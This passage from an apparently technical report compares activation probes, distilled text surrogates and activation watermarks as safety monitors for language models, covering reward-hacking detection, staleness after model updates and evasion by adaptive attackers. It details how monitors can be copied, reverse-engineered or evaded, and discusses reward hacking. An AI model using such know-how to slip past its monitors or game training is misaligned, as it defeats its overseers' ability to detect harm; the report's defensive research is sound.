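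A probe doesn't always fail when its host model changes. The probes tested on distilled versions of their hosts, described earlier, still partly worked but raised more false alarms. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested a monitor on fine-tuned models that weren't used to train it. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a training objective instead of doing what its designers wanted, for example by padding an answer with whatever a grader rewards.

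They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, training one adapter per model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both adapters and fitted a linear classifier at each monitored layer to tell the two apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers and raises an alarm at 0.5. To test it, they trained more adapters on mixtures of the two kinds of data and used GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the ground truth. The table gives the monitor's F1 when the models answered directly.

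| Reward-hacking share of the training data | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% (used to train the monitor) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor worked about as well on the new mixtures as on the adapter it was trained on. On Llama it was weakest when reward hacking made up only 5% of the data, the kind of slight contamination an operator is most likely to overlook. When the models reasoned in writing, Llama's signal was strongest early on and then faded, while Qwen's grew towards the end. A monitor that stopped reading early to save compute might therefore work on Llama but miss much of the signal on Qwen.

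This is encouraging for small changes, but it is a mild test of whether a monitor goes stale. All the adapters for a model share the same base weights, and every mixture lies between two extremes that the monitor was trained on. A new release may change the base weights and introduce behaviour that neither extreme contained. The classifiers also learned to identify which adapter had produced an activation, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so they may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning data. That could explain why the monitor's average probability rose with the share of reward-hacking examples. A text surrogate could track such a rise only to the extent that the answers reflected it.

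An operator can put a limit on how stale a surrogate has become. Let R_old be the readout on the previous host, R_new the refitted readout on the new one, and S the surrogate. By the same reasoning as for errors,

P(S ≠ R_new) ≤ P(S ≠ R_old) + P(R_old ≠ R_new)

If the surrogate disagreed with the old readout on 3% of a saved set of tool calls, and the new readout disagrees with the old one on 4% of them, the surrogate disagrees with the new readout on at most 7%. To measure the disagreement between the readouts, the operator needs only the old readout's stored verdicts and one run of the new host over the saved calls. Because flags are rare, the operator should also compare the readouts separately on the flagged calls.

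The customer can't do that run for the closed coding agent because they can't read either version's activations. If the surrogate imitates a readout on a separate open model such as Gemma 2 9B, updates to the agent don't make the readout outdated, since Gemma's weights stay the same. But the surrogate's score then reflects how Gemma processes the agent's text, so a change in the agent's own computation affects the score only if it also changes the text.

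## Resistance to deliberate evasion

A host update can weaken a monitor by accident, but an attacker deliberately looks for a version of a harmful request that works on the host and raises no alarm. Against such an attacker, the monitor's average accuracy matters less than whether such a version exists and how hard it is to find.

### A second gap

A readout misses some harmful cases, and a surrogate can also let through harmful cases that the readout would have caught. These additional misses may be rare in ordinary traffic, but an attacker can look for them.

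Suppose there are 1,000 working ways to write the coding agent's password leak. The readout misses 20 of them and the surrogate misses 60, including 15 that both miss.

| Arrangement | Versions that get through |
|---|---|
| Readout alone | 20 |
| Surrogate alone | 60 |
| Surrogate first, readout on what it flags | 65 |
| Both on everything, alarm if either flags | 15 |

An attacker who tried versions at random would need about 50 attempts on average against the readout and 17 against the surrogate. The third arrangement is the weakest because, as in any two-stage monitor, an attacker can evade it by getting past either stage. The fourth is the strongest, but the readout has to run on everything, so the surrogate saves no compute.

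Cunningham and colleagues argued in 2025 that even a slightly worse first stage could help attackers a lot if attacks against it are easier to find. This has not been shown for text surrogates. Paid attackers have tested Constitutional Classifiers++, but its first stage is a probe rather than a text surrogate.

An operator could reduce the problem by sending a random 5% of cleared cases to the readout anyway. If the readout can detect the attack, someone who used it 20 times would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being caught at least once. A single attempt would have only a 5% chance of being caught, so sampling wouldn't reliably prevent a one-off leak.

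The evidence on how distillation affects robustness is indirect. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains one model to behave like a host and its guard together. It predicts that the resulting model will inherit weaknesses from both, but does not measure this.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied image classifiers that learn from a robust teacher's soft targets on deliberately altered images. If the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of p, the student's loss is

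p × (loss for the correct answer) + (1 − p) × (loss for the wrong one)

More robust teachers often failed to produce more robust students, and sometimes produced less robust ones. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each design and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong, finding 8,979 for the smallest design and 1,559 for the largest. A confident teacher, with p near 1, pushes the student to fit these images even though the student can't represent the features the teacher relies on, so the student memorises noise. A teacher with p near 0.5 does less damage. By analogy, adding attacks to a tiny surrogate's training data could make the surrogate less robust on the cases where the readout depends most on the host's greater capacity.

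### Monitors that attackers can copy

A probe needs the host model's activations, which outsiders can't compute if the weights are secret. Seq2feature, by contrast, is a small file that runs on an ordinary processor. Anyone who obtained a surrogate like that could test text against it as often as they liked without the operator knowing.

Keeping the monitor's file private helps, but outsiders can also learn about the monitor from its behaviour. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, found that outsiders could approximate a hosted guardrail from its answers alone. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that attacks developed on one language model transferred better to a second model after the first was distilled from the second. These results support parts of the copying argument, though neither study tested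 a surrogate for a readout.

A readout on an open host is little better protected. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, measured how often harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B evaded a probe set to a 1% false positive rate. Attacks that took no account of the probe evaded it 75% of the time. Attacks developed against a separately trained probe on the same host evaded it 93% of the time. An operator who monitors a closed agent by probing Gemma 2 9B as it processes the agent's text would face the same problem, since anyone can download Gemma and train a similar probe. The surrogate's disadvantage is therefore greatest when the alternative is a readout on a closed host.

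### Probes and text classifiers under attack

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reported that probes withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers at every level of attacker access, and that the two made uncorrelated errors. However, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that activation monitors are not robust to attackers with full access. It also found that some designs hold up better than others and that evasion can make the host model worse at a complex task.

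That last result suggests a possible advantage of readouts. The host uses the same activations to produce its answer, so changing them enough to fool a monitor may spoil the answer. A text surrogate does a separate computation, so an attacker could mislead it without disturbing the host's. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that probes could also be more vulnerable to direct attack because they are part of the attacked model. Their comparison couldn't settle this, because the attackers whose prompts they used had targeted other models and didn't know about the probes.

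The Gemini study includes two tests that the earlier comparison of long and multi-turn prompts left out. In one, Kramár and colleagues applied publicly known attack methods to short harmful requests. In the other, a language model rewrote the requests to hide their purpose.

| Monitor | Known attacks missed | Rewritten requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.6% | 33.9% |
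| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Linear probe, average | 70.5% | 47.6% |

The selected probe was the best of these five on known attacks but the second worst on rewritten requests, so success on a public collection of attacks is a poor guide to success on new ones. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

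A high AUROC does not make a monitor hard to evade. Suppose a monitor scores every harmless case below 0.4 and every harmful one above 0.7. Its AUROC is 1. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who finds a harmful version that scores 0.45 gets past the monitor, although 0.45 is still higher than any harmless score. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes this distinction after testing its own detector. Attacks that were not aimed at the detector succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with one host and 47 of 50 with another, and the detector flagged none of them.

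Results also vary between host models. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe caught 65% of attacks designed with the probe in mind on a Llama model, but none on a Mistral model. In *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues built software for running probes, SAEs and transcoders as live defences. One set of probes cut the success rate of a standard collection of attacks on Qwen3-4B from 39.4% to 3.3%. The researchers did not test resistance to adaptive attackers, which they treat as a property of each readout.

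Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, came closest to testing a readout and a text monitor against the same adaptive attacker. They trained a probe on layer 24 of Qwen3-4B to detect prompt injection and compared it with an off-the-shelf text classifier. The harmless test questions used vocabulary typical of attacks. On attacks not aimed at the probe, AUROC was 0.993 for the probe and 0.709 for the classifier. On attacks designed with full access to the probe, recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 100% to 48% for the probe and from 62.5% to 60% for the classifier.

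The classifier, though the weaker monitor, outperformed the probe because the attack targeted the probe. The classifier had not learned from the probe, however. A faithful surrogate might have failed along with the probe because it would share more of its weaknesses, while a less faithful one might have withstood the attack as the classifier did. An operator who wants a backup for a probe may therefore get more protection from an independent text monitor than from a close copy.

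Wen and colleagues also tested attacks with altered spelling. A probe on the first layer, where activations still mostly reflect the tokens, caught only 13% of these attacks, while a probe on layer 24 caught them all. A surrogate that relies on particular words would probably do badly on these attacks too, even if it matched the layer-24 probe on normal spelling.

### A watermark in the activations

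Aremu and colleagues designed a monitor that an attacker can't reproduce from public information. Their method, activation watermarking, fine-tunes the host so that harmful replies push its activations in a secret direction. The attacker may know the method, have the original host's weights and send the deployed model unlimited prompts, but doesn't know the secret key or see the detector's verdicts.

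The key determines a random vector w for each monitored layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 3,584 entries per vector, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√3,584, or 0.017, so guessing a direction close to w is hopeless. The basic measurement, c_t, is the cosine between w and the activation vector at token t, or the sum of these cosines if the operator monitors several layers. Fine-tuning then minimises the sum of the following terms over the tokens of each reply:

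harmful reply: KL_t − λ a_t c_t

harmless reply: KL_t + λ a_t c_t

KL_t measures how far the host's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, so this term keeps its writing close to the original. The other term, whose strength is set by λ, turns the activations towards w in harmful replies and away from it in harmless ones. A text guard marks where the harmful content begins, and the weight a_t rises from 0 at that point to 1 at the end of the reply. The training data are harmful and harmless replies from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Aremu and colleagues describe this as distilling a text monitor into the host, the reverse of building a text surrogate.

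At runtime the detector averages c_t over the reply, giving later tokens more weight. For an example reply of four tokens with cosines of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is 1.05 / 2.5 = 0.42. The operator uses harmless replies to set the threshold. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate. The middle column covers four families of attacks designed without regard to the monitor. For the last column, the attacker practised on a stand-in for the monitor: a related guard model, another probe, or a watermark detector with a different key.

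| Monitor | Missed, attacks not aimed at the monitor | Missed, attacks developed on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 64–90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 39–88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 33–86% | 93% |
| Watermark, key unknown | 34–68% | 37% |
| Watermark, key known | – | 100% |

The probe and the watermark used the same training data and layers, so comparing them isolates the effect of the key. The last row is 100% because Aremu and colleagues kept only attacks that had already evaded the detector with that key, so it doesn't measure how easy evasion is with the key. Between 24% and 59% of those attacks also evaded detectors with other keys.

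Practising on several keys didn't seem to help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded four detectors at once, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded a fifth. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%. Aremu and colleagues believe the remaining evasion comes from replies that activate the watermark only weakly under any key.

Using the attack method behind the last column, attackers evaded the watermark 68% of the time when they ignored the monitor, but only 37% of the time when they practised on the wrong key. Aremu and colleagues explain that evading one key doesn't carry over to another. That would explain why practice didn't help, but not why it made the attack less successful. The two sets of harmful replies probably differed in other ways, so the comparison between monitors in the last column is more reliable than the drop from 68% to 37%.

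The watermark slightly reduced the host's abilities. Averaged over ten training runs, scores fell by 2.2 percentage points on a programming test, 1.3 and 1.7 on two mathematics tests, and 1.4 on an instruction-following test. Three other scores changed by less than a point. Fine-tuning took about four hours on one workstation GPU, and the method adds as little computation at runtime as a linear probe.

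Separate directions can also show which rule a reply broke. Aremu and colleagues taught the model secrets about 20 invented people and assigned each person a separate direction. When the model disclosed a secret, the strongest direction was the right person's 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. An operator might be able to use a similar method to identify which customer's password had leaked, but these secrets were in the model's weights, whereas the coding agent reads passwords from files.

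The protection also depends on hiding the detector's verdicts from attackers. The tests didn't include an attacker who can query the detector, but a runtime monitor that blocks tool calls reveals its verdict each time it blocks one. Aremu and colleagues intended the detector for reviewing successful attacks afterward, which doesn't require an immediate response.

### Copying a keyed detector from text

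A text-only surrogate can't measure the watermark, and the training keeps the host's writing close to the original, so the text contains little trace of the key. For a fixed host and key, the text still determines the detector's score, and a surrogate could try to learn it from recorded scores. One can think of the score as two parts:

score with key k = g(text) + r_k(text)

The part g is the same for every key and mostly reflects whether the reply is harmful. The part r_k varies with the key, and an attacker can't predict it. A small student would probably learn g first, because g depends on the meaning of the text and r_k on details of one fine-tuned host. If so, surrogates for two different keys would be nearly the same classifier. An attacker could then train their own surrogate with any key and practise evading it, which is the weakness the watermark was meant to remove.

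This is an inference, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could train one surrogate on each of two keys and check whether each surrogate agrees more with its own key's detector than with the other detector. If a surrogate doesn't, it has learned nothing specific to its key.

Putting a text surrogate in front of a watermarked host wouldn't preserve the protection either, since an attacker could target the surrogate without having to evade the keyed detector. The operator of the closed coding agent also can't fine-tune it without its weights. They could watermark their own copy of Gemma and run the agent's text through it, but Aremu and colleagues tested the method only on the watermarked model's own replies.

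### The same adversary for both

Nobody has tested a surrogate and its original readout against the same adaptive adversary. Wen and colleagues tested two monitors against one adversary, but neither monitor was a copy of the other, and the adversary targeted only the probe.

A fuller experiment would compare a probe, a small text classifier trained on the probe's scores (the surrogate), and a classifier of the same size trained on ordinary labels. Defenders would attack each monitor in turn with the same effort, and test all three on every set of attacks at the same false positive rate. The most important figure would be the share of harmful cases that the probe flags but the surrogate misses in attacks aimed at the surrogate, because it measures the second gap under deliberate evasion. Comparing the two classifiers would show whether training on the probe's scores makes a classifier harder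 to evade than training on ordinary labels does.
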